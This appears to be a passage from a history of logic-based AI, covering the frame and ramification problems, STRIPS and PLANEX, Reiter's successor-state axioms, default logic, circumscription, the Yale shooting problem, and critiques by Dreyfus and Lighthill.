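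If a frame axiom is missing, the prover fails to prove that a good plan works, whereas a missing qualification lets it prove that a bad plan works. Adding qualifications as further conditions is not a simple fix, because the prover then has to establish every one of them. Before telephoning, p would need a proof that nobody had inked out the number.

McCarthy and Hayes proposed a "normally" operator. If dialing normally leads to a conversation, a program may conclude that it probably will this time, unless there is a statement to the contrary, for example that the telephone system is broken. They warned that the idea was very tentative and might prove useless.

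Failed actions are hard to describe in logic. In one well-known formalization from 1987, an action whose preconditions are not met has no guaranteed effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not distinguish actions nobody can attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from actions one can attempt without success, such as withdrawing money from an empty account.

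### Effects at one remove

Actions also have indirect effects. When a person walks into a room, their shirt enters too. The ramification problem is how to describe such effects without listing them separately for every action.

The standard example comes from *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin, 1995). A suitcase has two locks and is open exactly when both locks are open. The left lock is already open, so when someone opens the right one, the suitcase opens.

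Suppose a suitcase springs open when both its locks are open, and someone opens the right lock while the left is already open. A designer could write "the suitcase is open if and only if both locks are open" as a constraint on every situation. Combined with the presumption that things stay as they are, this constraint allows two outcomes: the suitcase opens, or it stays shut and the left lock snaps closed. Each outcome changes one thing besides the right lock, so the presumption doesn't rule out either. Lin argued that constraints that mention only whether fluents are true are too weak, and he added a predicate, `Caused`, to the situation calculus. With it, a designer can state that two open locks cause the suitcase to be open, without implying that a shut suitcase causes a lock to close.

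McIlraith (1997) observes in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* that constraints can also restrict what an agent can do. Suppose a loading bay has room for only one trolley and is already full when a robot pushes a second trolley toward it. The second trolley might push the first one out, which would be an indirect effect of the push. Or it may not be able to get in, which would make an empty bay a precondition of the push. Both outcomes satisfy the constraint that the bay holds at most one trolley, so the designer needs to know more about trolleys to tell which one applies.

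### STRIPS: listing only what changes

The robot cart for which Green had written axioms was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute worked on from 1966 to 1972. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) wrote that the frame problem had prevented Green's planner from solving nontrivial problems. Their own planner, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver (STRIPS), still used logic to reason about a single situation, but not to get from one situation to the next.

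STRIPS represents a situation as a list of sentences in predicate logic, called a world model. A designer describes each action by a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For `push(k, m, n)`, which means pushing object k from m to n, these are:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot is at m, and k is at m. |
| Delete list | The robot is at m. k is at m. |
| Add list | The robot is at n. k is at n. |

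To predict the effect of a push, STRIPS removes the sentences on the delete list, inserts those on the add list and keeps everything else. The assumption that unlisted facts stay the same is built into the program, so there are no frame axioms. For the robot with 100 actions, the designer writes 100 short descriptions.

The delete list of a STRIPS operator also removes outdated sentences, which was not possible with the airport premises or a plain knowledge base. The logic is still monotonic, so adding premises cannot withdraw a conclusion, but STRIPS gives the prover a different set of premises for each situation.

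To find a plan, STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the current model. If the proof fails, STRIPS looks for actions whose effects would allow the proof to continue, and makes their preconditions new goals. For example, suppose the robot is at a and the goal is to be at b. The proof fails, but going from some place m to b would add the missing sentence. The precondition is that the robot is at m. The model contains the sentence that the robot is at a, so setting m to a satisfies the precondition, and the plan is to go from a to b.

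Fikes and Nilsson also had to handle sentences derived from other sentences. If two boxes have neighboring positions, the program may derive and store the sentence that they are next to each other. When the robot pushes one box away, that sentence becomes false, but it isn't on the delete list for pushing. STRIPS therefore recorded which basic sentences each derived sentence depended on, and checked that those basic sentences were all still in the model before using the derived one.

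This protects against conclusions that have lost their support, but it cannot supply an effect that the designer forgot. If a robot pushes a table with a lamp on it, and the designer forgot to specify that the lamp moves too, the program updates only the table's position. In *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, Lin (2003) notes that in a large C program it is hard to list how changing one pointer affects all the others, although the principle is simply that pointers to the same memory location change together. In Lin's system, a designer writes the direct effects and a few causal rules, and the system works out the complete lists of effects.

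### How PLANEX repaired a plan

A STRIPS plan works if the model of the world is accurate and each action has the effects listed in its description. Neither was certain for a real robot, so a second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution. Fikes (1971) describes PLANEX in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*.

For each point in a plan, PLANEX computed a kernel, the set of sentences that must be true at that point for the rest of the plan to succeed. It worked backward from the end. The kernel after the last step consists of the sentences that STRIPS used to prove the goal. The kernel before any step consists of the sentences that STRIPS used to prove the step's precondition, plus everything in the next kernel that the step does not add.

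Before each action, PLANEX tried to prove a kernel from the current model, starting with the last. If the final kernel held, the task was done. If an earlier one held, PLANEX ran the step that came after it, so it could skip steps or repeat one. If no kernel held, it called STRIPS to find a new plan that would make one of them true. Since each test required a proof, PLANEX arranged the kernels in a table and tested each sentence at most once per search. When it could not prove a sentence, it ruled out every kernel that contained that sentence.

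Fikes illustrated this with an anticipated run, not a record of an actual one. The task is to push three boxes together. Boxes 1 and 2 are already side by side, but the model has box 1 in the wrong place. The model also lacks box 5 and wrongly shows door 1 as open. STRIPS plans to push box 1 to box 2, go through door 1 to the next room, and bring back box 3. The run continues as follows:

1. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into box 5. It backs up, takes a picture and adds the box to the model.
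2. PLANEX orders the same step again. The robot takes a new route to where it believes box 1 is, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the position of box 1.
3. PLANEX can now prove that boxes 1 and 2 are together, so it skips the push and sends the robot to door 1.
4. The robot finds the door closed and corrects the model. No kernel holds any longer.
5. STRIPS finds a route through doors 2 and 3 by which the robot can bring box 3 into the room. PLANEX then returns to the original plan and orders its last step, pushing box 3 to box 2.

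PLANEX compared the kernels only with the robot's model of the room. The routines that moved the robot also observed the room, and they detected that door 1 was closed only when the robot reached it. If an action failed and its routine did not update the model, the same kernel would still hold and PLANEX would order the same action again. The procedure that Fikes published has no limit on these repetitions.

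### What Shakey's rooms had to be like

Shakey could work only in surroundings that fit the vocabulary of its model. Fikes's example has named rooms, doors that connect known rooms and are either open or closed, and boxes that the robot can push. The model gives each object one position, as coordinates in feet. None of the four types of action in the example opens a door, so the robot needed another route if a door was closed. If it bumped into something, it also had to be able to describe the object from a picture. In *Shakey The Robot*, Nilsson (1984) describes the robot's ability to perceive and model its environment as limited, and its tasks as planning, finding routes and rearranging simple objects.

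The rooms also had to change slowly, apart from the changes the robot made itself. STRIPS describes only the robot's own actions, so it predicts that everything else will stay the same. PLANEX could recover from a closed door because the model could represent whether a door was open or closed. At best, the robot could have photographed a person walking through the room and recorded them as an obstacle, at a position that would soon be out of date.

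### Reiter's successor-state axioms

In 1991 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a way to state the no-change assumption in ordinary predicate logic. The designer first collects all the ways in which an action can make a given fluent $F$ true, and all the ways in which an action can make it false. Call these conditions $\gamma_F^+$ and $\gamma_F^-$. The successor-state axiom for $F$ is then (leaving out the person who acts):

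$$F(\mathrm{result}(a, s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^+(a, s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \lnot \gamma_F^-(a, s)\big)$$

In words, $F$ holds after an action if and only if either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

Suppose p can acquire a telephone only by buying it and lose it only by giving it away. Then p has the telephone after an action if and only if the action was buying it, or p had it before and the action was not giving it away. The designer must also state that looking up a number is a different action from giving something away. It follows that p still has the telephone in s1, so this part of the 1969 proof is valid.

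There is one such axiom for each fluent, so the robot with 100 actions and 50 fluents needs 50 successor-state axioms in place of up to 5,000 frame axioms. It also needs a precondition axiom for each action, which brings the total to 150. If each action changes two fluents, the 50 axioms list 200 effects, or four each on average. Having fewer axioms to write does not necessarily make proofs shorter. To prove that a box is still in place after ten unrelated actions, the prover may have to apply the axiom ten times, whereas STRIPS leaves the sentence about the box on its list.

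The axiom depends on the words "only if". From a list of known effects, the prover can infer what buying a telephone or giving one away does, but it can't rule out other ways of losing one. To get the axiom, the designer has to assume that the list contains every cause of change, which is in effect a closed-world assumption about causes. Lin notes that Reiter also needed a consistency assumption, that no action makes the same fluent both true and false.

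If a colleague borrows the telephone while p is turning the pages, the prover still derives that p has the telephone, because that cause is not on the list. The delivery robot from the first section has the same problem if its axioms cover only its own actions. None of those actions moves Kim, so the prover can prove that Kim is in room 123 after any sequence of them. The successor-state axiom makes it possible to prove where Kim will be later, but the conclusion is false once Kim leaves the room.

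In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe the situation calculus as limited because it does not allow hidden outside actions, unnamed events, simultaneous actions or continuous actions. One contributor to the *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change* defined a situation as a finite sequence of actions: "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." By that definition, two situations can differ only if different actions led to them, so nothing can happen between one action and the next.

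To correct the list for a new action, the designer has to rewrite the axiom for every fluent that the action affects. Suppose that the designer introduces lending and adds only the statement that p no longer has a telephone after lending it. The old axiom still implies that p has it, so the knowledge base contradicts itself as soon as p has a telephone to lend. The qualification problem also remains. Lin's system requires one precondition for each action that specifies exactly when an agent can perform it, which McCarthy and Hayes had found impractical to write for a telephone call. Other researchers instead treated persistence as a default, which led to the Yale shooting problem, in which the defaults allow a loaded gun to become unloaded without anyone unloading it.

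### The philosophers' frame problem

Some philosophers thought the frame problem was a symptom of a larger problem. Gryz retells a story by Daniel Dennett in which a robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. This robot proves that pulling the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn.

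The first robot has a ramification problem, since the bomb's movement is an indirect effect. The second has all the knowledge it needs but cannot tell which consequences are worth deducing, and no choice of axioms obviously solves that problem. Gryz illustrates how relevance depends on the circumstances. If the battery were on the floor, the bomb on the wagon would not matter. If it were cold enough outside to freeze the bomb, pulling out the wagon would be safe, so the temperature, which the robot had ignored, would matter. Bar-Hillel had made much the same objection to the advice taker in 1958.

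Jerry Fodor questioned the assumption that an action leaves most things unchanged. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on, so switching on the refrigerator turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. How much an action changes thus depends on which properties one counts, and Fodor argued that nobody knew how to choose the right ones.

Patrick Hayes replied that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray Shanahan pointed out that fridgeons are easy to formalize in the situation calculus. One way is to make "the refrigerator is on" a fluent and define a fridgeon as any particle in a situation where that fluent is true. Flipping the switch then changes only that fluent, and whether a particle is a fridgeon follows from the definition.

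According to the encyclopedia, a more troublesome example is "grue", an artificial color described by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing can stay grue only by changing from green to blue at some point. If grue is a fluent, the presumption that things stay the same supports both a change of color and no change. The encyclopedia describes this difficulty as peripheral, because designers choose a small set of fluents for each domain and would not choose grue.

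That reply is adequate for the logicians' problem of describing change concisely once somebody has chosen the fluents. But a person still has to choose them, and the encyclopedia's author knew of no systematic account of how to do so. Fodor's example fails, but his question about choosing properties remains open. Gryz doubted Shanahan's verdict that the frame problem was "more-or-less solved", and asked where the thinking machines were that the problem had been holding up. This is a weak argument against the technical solutions, because a concise way to state what stays the same is not enough to produce a thinking machine. Nor would it have saved Dennett's second robot. With a suitable successor-state axiom, the robot could prove in a few steps that the bomb moves with the wagon, but it would still have to consider the bomb before it considered the walls.

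## Reasoning that can withdraw its conclusions, 1974 to 1987

STRIPS could drop an outdated sentence only because a program outside the logic deleted it. Marvin Minsky, of MIT, thought logic itself was at fault. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he attacked systems that completely separate facts from the general laws of inference. Such systems could handle simple cases, he wrote, but nobody had made one work with a realistically large set of facts.

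Minsky complained that, because logic is monotonic, a designer has no direct way to tell a program which conclusions not to draw. If the designer adds axioms about relevance, the program still derives all the irrelevant conclusions, plus statements that they are irrelevant.

Minsky also complained that a designer could not control how a program used its axioms. Nearness ought to be transitive, but a program that applies this rule without limit will conclude that everything is near everything else. Bar-Hillel had made the same objection about `at` in 1958. Minsky wanted to block the rule after, say, three uses unless there was a good reason for a fourth, and he saw no way to write that as an axiom.

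Minsky also objected that logic has no way to represent "usually". A robot that wants to cross a road can't demand a proof that no car is coming, because usually no such proof exists. Accurate axioms about blind driveways and speeding drivers make the proof even harder. If the robot has read in a physics book that intense fields bend light, it might have to rule out an invisible car. Eventually, Minsky wrote, the robot has to weigh the risk of dying against the value of getting something done.

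Minsky's alternative was to store knowledge in "frames". A frame describes a typical thing or situation and includes advice on which departures from it matter. In one example, the frame for a platypus takes over everything in the frame for a mammal except the part about live birth. (These frames have nothing to do with the frame problem. McCarthy later complained that Minsky's choice of word had confused matters.)

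According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Minsky apparently meant to discredit logic in AI, but McCarthy, Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle took his criticisms as a challenge to develop nonmonotonic logics. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), McCarthy granted that some human reasoning is not deduction, but replied that this intuition alone does not explain what is missing from logic or how to supply it. He thought the missing kind of reasoning could be defined exactly and used alongside deduction. In *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, McDermott and Doyle had in mind programs that act on incomplete information and so have to make predictions and revise them after new observations.

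Reasoning is nonmonotonic if new information can lead the reasoner to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Philosophers had studied it as "defeasible reasoning" since at least the 1950s. According to Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, AI researchers rediscovered it without knowing of the philosophers' work. In 1980 McCarthy, Reiter, and McDermott and Doyle each published a formal system for it.

### Treating whatever is not listed as false

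Some programs already reasoned this way. Minsky pointed out that in PLANNER, an AI programming language, a programmer could have the robot try to prove that a car *is* coming, and cross if it failed. McCarthy's note *Who did what in non-monotonic reasoning* (1984) mentions the same method in two other languages, Micro-Planner and Prolog, which treat a statement as false when an attempt to prove it fails.

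Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave this practice a precise form, the closed-world assumption. For every basic statement $P(c)$ that does not follow from the knowledge base, one adds its negation:

$$\text{if } KB \nvdash P(c), \text{ add } \lnot P(c)$$

Suppose a traveler asks whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to New York, and the airline's table of flights does not list that route. In ordinary logic, the answer to a query of this type is "I don't know", as Simi (2017) puts it in the lecture slides *AI Fundamentals*. Under the closed-world assumption, a route missing from the table is taken not to exist, so the answer is no. People read timetables this way, and it spares an airline that serves 50 cities with 200 direct routes from listing the 2,250 routes it does not fly. If Air Canada starts flying the route and a clerk enters it, the answer changes to yes,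 and nobody has to delete the old answer because it was never in the table.

The assumption is safe if the table is complete. Reiter wrote that it presumes total knowledge of the subject. In *On Reasoning by Default*, a survey from the following year, he considered what happens if nobody knows whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago. The table has no entry for the route, so the program answers that there is no such flight. If the flight exists, the answer is wrong, and the traveler can't tell it from a "no" that the airline has checked.

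The assumption can also produce a contradiction. If the knowledge base contains only "the outer door is locked or the inner door is locked", neither half follows from it, so the assumption adds that neither door is locked, which contradicts that sentence. Reiter proved that the assumption cannot cause a contradiction in a consistent knowledge base whose sentences each have at most one positive conclusion, like those in the first version of the delivery robot's knowledge base. Even then, the assumption can add a false denial, such as the one about Chicago, which is consistent with the rest of the table.

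Negative facts remain useful for checking updates. In Reiter's example, toy block C2 supports block C3. If someone adds that C3 supports C2, the program can detect the mistake only if it has a rule that two blocks never support each other, although it can answer ordinary questions without that rule.

### The cost of leaving something open

Reasoning also takes less computation when knowledge is complete. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, gave the example of a small university database that lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. In predicate logic, it does not follow that there are exactly two such courses, because both names might refer to the same course and there might be others that the database does not list. If we assume that different names refer to different courses and that the list is complete, a program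 can find the number by counting the listed courses.

Counting entries no longer works if the program is told that csc148 or csc149 (or both) is a computer science course, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. Since csc149 has an odd number, it can't be a computer science course, so csc148 must be one. That makes three computer science courses, but the program has to deduce the third because no entry lists csc148 as a computer science course.

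A sentence such as "one of these two doors is locked" forces the program to reason by cases. Suppose that the delivery robot must pass through an outer and an inner door to reach a storeroom, and somebody has recorded that one of them is locked but not which. The prover first assumes that the outer door is locked and finds that the robot needs a key. It then assumes that the inner door is locked, gets the same result, and concludes that the robot needs a key. One pair of doors gives two cases, ten independent pairs give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. A good prover can often avoid most of the cases, but computer scientists strongly believe that no method avoids exponential growth on every problem of this kind.

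Levesque and Brachman described this as a trade-off between expressiveness (the range of things a language can state) and tractability (whether a program can draw the conclusions in a reasonable time). They argued that the expressive power of predicate logic lies mainly in what it lets one leave unsaid. For example, one can state that Bill has a male cousin without saying who he is. A map can't show that a river passes through one of two distant towns without showing which.

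Levesque and Brachman showed that a small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. They studied a simple language for describing types of things, such as "a person whose friends are all doctors". The task was to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. Their algorithm takes time at most proportional to the square of the length of the descriptions. They then extended the language to also express "a person whose *male* friends are all doctors", and proved that this made the task as hard as the general problem of reasoning by cases.

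One could instead stop the prover after a fixed time and have it answer "unknown". Levesque and Brachman objected that the answers would then depend on the program as well as on what the knowledge base implies. They accepted that a prover may work well on most questions, but a robot that calls it constantly needs it to be reliable, and nobody could say what an average question was like.

Levesque and Brachman noted that, according to the best formal accounts, reasoning with defaults is even harder than reasoning without them, although defaults seem like a natural way to save time. Before applying a default, a program must establish that it cannot prove the contrary, and in predicate logic the search for such a proof may never end.

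### Reiter's default logic

Reiter explained in *On Reasoning by Default* why ordinary logic has trouble with "birds fly". If the axioms state that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly, they contradict each other as soon as there is a penguin. The designer could instead write that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on. But then a prover given only that Tweety is a bird can't conclude that she flies, because it would first have to prove that she is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception.

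In the logic that Reiter published in 1980, defaults are rules of inference, separate from the axioms. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give their general form as:

$$\frac{\alpha : M\beta}{\gamma}$$

Under this rule, one concludes γ from α if β is consistent with everything else one believes. For birds, α is "x is a bird", and both β and γ are "x flies".

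This definition is circular, because which defaults apply depends on what the program believes, and what it believes depends on which defaults apply. Reiter's solution was to define an extension, a set of beliefs that a reasoner could settle on. An extension contains:

- all the axioms;
- everything that follows from its own members by deduction;
- the conclusion γ of each default for which it contains α and does not contain the negation of β;
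- nothing that the axioms and the applicable defaults do not support.

To test whether a set is an extension, one starts from the axioms and applies the defaults, checking each for consistency with the proposed set. The set is an extension if this process produces exactly that set.

If the only axiom is that Tweety is a bird, there is one extension, and in it Tweety flies. Suppose the designer then adds the axioms that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. The extension must now contain "Tweety does not fly", which blocks the default. The program withdraws its conclusion that Tweety flies, and the designer doesn't have to change the rule about birds.

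The same method can handle Kim's move. If "Kim is in room 123" is a default, the designer can add that Kim is in room 210 and that nobody is in two rooms at once. The program then withdraws the belief that Kim is in room 123. In ordinary logic, the same additions led to a contradiction. Doyle's truth maintenance systems produced similar revisions in working programs by recording which beliefs depended on which.

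Two defaults can also conflict. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If the program applies the default about Quakers first, it concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, which blocks the default about Republicans. If it starts with the default about Republicans, it concludes the opposite. The theory therefore has two extensions, and the logic has no rule for choosing between them.

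Reiter held that a reasoner selects one extension and works within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that no procedure can isolate a single extension, and they counted a sentence as a conclusion only if it is in every extension. By that standard, one can conclude only that Nixon either was or wasn't a pacifist. That seems right for Nixon, but the same problem arises if the designer writes that penguins *usually* don't fly. The default about birds then conflicts with the default about penguins, and the question of whether a penguin flies is left open, although most people would let the more specific default win. Plain default logic cannot let one default override another, so later versions added priorities.

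### McCarthy's circumscription

McCarthy approached defaults through the qualification problem. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, he discussed a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagined a listener who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, the listener replies that it doesn't exclude one either. If bridges are then ruled out, he proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. These objections are all logically correct, because the puzzle doesn't exclude any of these possibilities.

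Circumscription is a rule for conjecturing that the things that must have a certain property, given the facts, are the only ones that have it. Let $A(P)$ be the facts about a property $P$, and let $A(\Phi)$ be the same sentences with some other property $\Phi$ in place of $P$. The circumscription of $P$ is:

$$A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

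In words, if a property $\Phi$ meets all the requirements that the facts place on $P$, and everything with $\Phi$ also has $P$, then nothing else has $P$. For example, suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. Let $\Phi$ be the property of being A, B or C. It meets the requirements, so A, B and C are the only blocks. If we add the fact that D is a block, this $\Phi$ no longer meets the requirements, and the conclusion no longer follows.

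A conclusion follows by ordinary deduction if it is true in all models of the facts, and by circumscription if it is true in all minimal models, those in which the set of things with property $P$ cannot be made any smaller. Circumscription thus avoids the contradiction that the closed-world assumption produces from a sentence with "or". If the only fact is that A is a block or B is a block, it follows by circumscription that either A is the only block or B is the only block.

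To deal with the listener's objections, the designer writes that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and circumscribes "prevents". If nothing in the facts implies a leak or a sea monster, the program concludes that the boat can cross. If the puzzle mentions a leak, the program no longer draws that conclusion. In later work, McCarthy used a general predicate, `ab`, for "abnormal". A designer writes that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and that penguins are abnormal, and then minimizes `ab`.

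McCarthy noted that circumscription works like a rule of inference in a puzzle because, by convention, the statement contains everything relevant. If six people actually came up to someone on a river bank with this problem, its results would only be conjectures, because there might well be a bridge. The conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. The results also depend on which predicates the designer chooses, so circumscribing "on" in a world of blocks may give different conclusions from circumscribing "above", even if the facts are the same.

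### The Yale shooting problem

The frame problem seemed an ideal case for these methods. *On Reasoning by Default* includes a version of Erik Sandewall's 1972 rule that every action leaves everything unchanged unless one can deduce otherwise. That single rule would replace all the frame axioms. McCarthy proposed to get the same effect by minimizing abnormality. Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, tried this on a very small example and found that it didn't work.

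In their example, someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person, whom later papers call Fred. The axioms are as follows (with f for a fluent, a for an action and s for a situation):

1. `holds(alive, s0)`: Fred is alive at the start.
2. `holds(loaded, result(load, s))`: after loading, the gun is loaded.
3. `holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))`: if the gun is loaded, shooting makes Fred dead, and this is an exception to the rule that he stays alive.
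4. `holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))`: whatever is true stays true after an action, unless it is abnormal with respect to that action.

No axiom mentions waiting, so waiting should change nothing. Firing does not empty the gun. The intended conclusion is obviously that Fred dies, but there are two minimal models:

| Situation | Intended outcome | Unintended outcome |
|---|---|---|
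| s0, at the start | Fred is alive | Fred is alive |
| s1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| s2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| s3, after shooting | Fred is dead, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| What is abnormal | Fred does not stay alive when shot | The gun does not stay loaded during the wait |

To reach the intended outcome, one assumes at each step that everything is normal unless the axioms require otherwise. The gun is loaded in s1, so it is still loaded in s2. Axiom 3 then makes the shooting an exception, and Fred dies.

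The unintended outcome results from making the assumptions in the opposite order. If we start with the last event and assume that it is normal for Fred to stay alive when shot, then by axiom 3 the gun can't have been loaded in s2. But it was loaded in s1, so by axiom 4 something abnormal must have happened during the wait to unload it.

Every model has at least one abnormality, either when Fred is shot, if the gun is loaded in s2, or during the wait, if it isn't. These two models have exactly one each, so both are minimal. Circumscription yields only what is true in both, which is that Fred is alive until the shot and either alive or dead after it.

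Hanks and McDermott showed that the same problem arises in Reiter's logic, which gives one extension for each outcome, and in the logic that McDermott had helped to invent. It also arose in a different notation for time, so the situation calculus was not the cause. In the Nixon example, two different defaults conflict, and it is reasonable not to choose between them. Here there is only one default, that things stay as they are, but applying it to the gun conflicts with applying it to Fred.

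The same difficulty arises for a delivery robot. Suppose the robot puts a parcel in its tray, waits for the elevator and then hands the parcel to Kim. The handover should make "Kim has no parcel" false, but the same default allows a model in which the parcel vanishes from the tray during the wait and Kim still has no parcel. A planner that acts only on what it can prove would therefore reject a good plan.

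### Making changes depend on causes

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. This gives the right result for the gun, because the shooting comes after the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz achieved something similar with a new version of circumscription that lets the designer specify that the program minimizes earlier abnormalities first.

Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied. Circumscription had been appealing because one simple, general rule would pick out the right conclusions. Now a designer had to work out which models to prefer for each type of problem, and then find a complicated axiom that produced them. They argued that the preference was the real theory and the axioms were "hopefully harmless decorations". McDermott's doubts about logic grew, and McCarthy (1986) soon replied, in *Logic in AI*, to what he called McDermott's recantation.

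Preferring late changes also gives bad explanations. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, discuss a "murder mystery" in which someone fires a gun, then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. The expected conclusion is that the gun was loaded. But assuming that changes happen as late as possible favors the explanation that the gun was empty and Fred died during the wait.

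Other researchers looked for the fault in the missing cause. Shooting a loaded gun causes death, but nothing causes a gun to unload itself while someone waits. From 1987, Lifschitz and Brian Haugh developed solutions based on causes, and others followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version by Hudson Turner from 1999, in which every fact in an acceptable model must have a cause. A fact can have a cause in one of these ways:

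- the designer stipulates that it is caused at the start;
- it is a direct or indirect effect of an action;
- it already had a cause in the previous situation, and it is still true.

If the gun is still loaded after the wait, that fact has a cause, because it was caused earlier and has persisted. If the gun is not loaded, that fact has no cause. No action unloaded the gun, and "not loaded" cannot have persisted from s1, when the gun was loaded. Turner's theory therefore excludes the unintended outcome without relying on the order of events.

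Like Lin's rule about the suitcase, Turner's causal rules work in only one direction. Suppose a car's engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery is not dead. In ordinary logic, if the ignition is on and the engine stays off, the battery must be dead. This inference helps explain why a car failed to start, but in prediction it allows turning the key to make a good battery go dead. If the rule is causal, the battery needs some other cause to go dead.

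Andrew Baker's 1989 solution kept circumscription but changed what could vary. He added axioms guaranteeing a situation for every combination of fluents, including one in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Shooting in that situation is abnormal whether or not the story reaches it. Assuming that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait therefore adds an abnormality and no longer avoids one.

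Reiter's successor-state axioms of 1991 give the intended answer without any defaults, because they list the actions that can unload a gun and waiting is not among them. Both these axioms and the causal theories miss any cause the designer left out, such as a friend of Fred's quietly emptying the gun. The original axioms did allow for an empty gun, but only by accident.

### When the normal case itself changes

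Defaults allow a program to act on incomplete knowledge. A robot can treat a corridor as clear because nobody has reported an obstacle, and if a report arrives, it can withdraw that conclusion without contradicting itself. The designer doesn't have to list all the obstacles in advance. But the robot can make this correction only if it receives the report and its knowledge base has the vocabulary to represent it.

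A default is also an assumption about the world, and it can become outdated like any other premise. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. The rule that things stay as they are works well over minutes but poorly over years, and their axioms don't distinguish between short and long waits.

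Suppose builders begin renovating the robot's building, so that most corridors are blocked on any given day. This is a concept shift, because the absence of a report is no longer good evidence that a corridor is clear. The staff can record each blocked corridor as an exception, and the program will correctly withdraw its conclusion about that corridor. But neither default logic nor circumscription takes account of the number of exceptions. If the staff have reported ninety of the building's hundred corridors as blocked, the program still concludes that the other ten are clear. Somebody has to notice that blocked corridors have become normal and rewrite the default.

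## The dispute over whether thinking is deduction, 1965 to 1991

McCarthy and his allies treated the gaps in default reasoning as open problems in logic, but Minsky and other critics thought the problems were more fundamental. Some held that much of what people know cannot be put into sentences. Others accepted sentences as a way to represent knowledge but doubted that any program could search through them in time.

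### Skills that nobody can write down

From 1965 onward, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized symbolic AI for assuming that people behave intelligently by applying rules to facts. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argued that everyday understanding consists largely of know-how, or skill at dealing with things and people, and that this skill is not a collection of facts.

One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society where gift exchange is important, handing back an identical object at once is an insult. The return gift must be different and come later, but how different and how much later depend on the occasion. Someone who has mastered the custom can even give a new kind of gift that everyone recognizes afterward as appropriate. A program with rules for all the accepted gifts could not have recognized the new one as appropriate.

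A defender of symbolic AI could answer that the skill is itself a set of rules, which people follow unconsciously. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, for example, maintained that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that anyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels now rides with invisible ones. He also replied with his brother Stuart's account of learning. A beginner at chess applies strict rules about features such as material balance. With experience, the player starts to see things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king side, and the right move is obvious to a grandmaster.

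The comparison refutes Feigenbaum's inference, but it doesn't show that experts follow no rules. People cannot observe most of what their brains do, so a grandmaster could have the experience of simply seeing the move whether or not their brain was following rules. Dreyfus acknowledged that nobody had proved this sort of AI impossible.

He also argued that a program with millions of facts could not find the relevant ones. It would have to classify the situation, search for facts that might matter in situations of that type, and then deduce which ones do. Each new fact makes the search longer, and so does each rule for guiding it, because the program has to search through the rules too. But the more people know about someone, the more easily they recall what is relevant. Unlike the argument about gifts, this objection would apply even if a designer managed to write everything down.

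### More facts, more combinations

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI to Britain's Science Research Council. He saw some value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the research on general-purpose robots and problem solvers that was supposed to link the two. He blamed the disappointing results largely on the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine the items in a knowledge base grows much faster than the knowledge base itself, so a method that works on a small test problem can be useless on a real one.

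A robot with 100 possible actions has a million possible three-step plans, which a computer can check quickly. But it has $10^{20}$ possible ten-step plans, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

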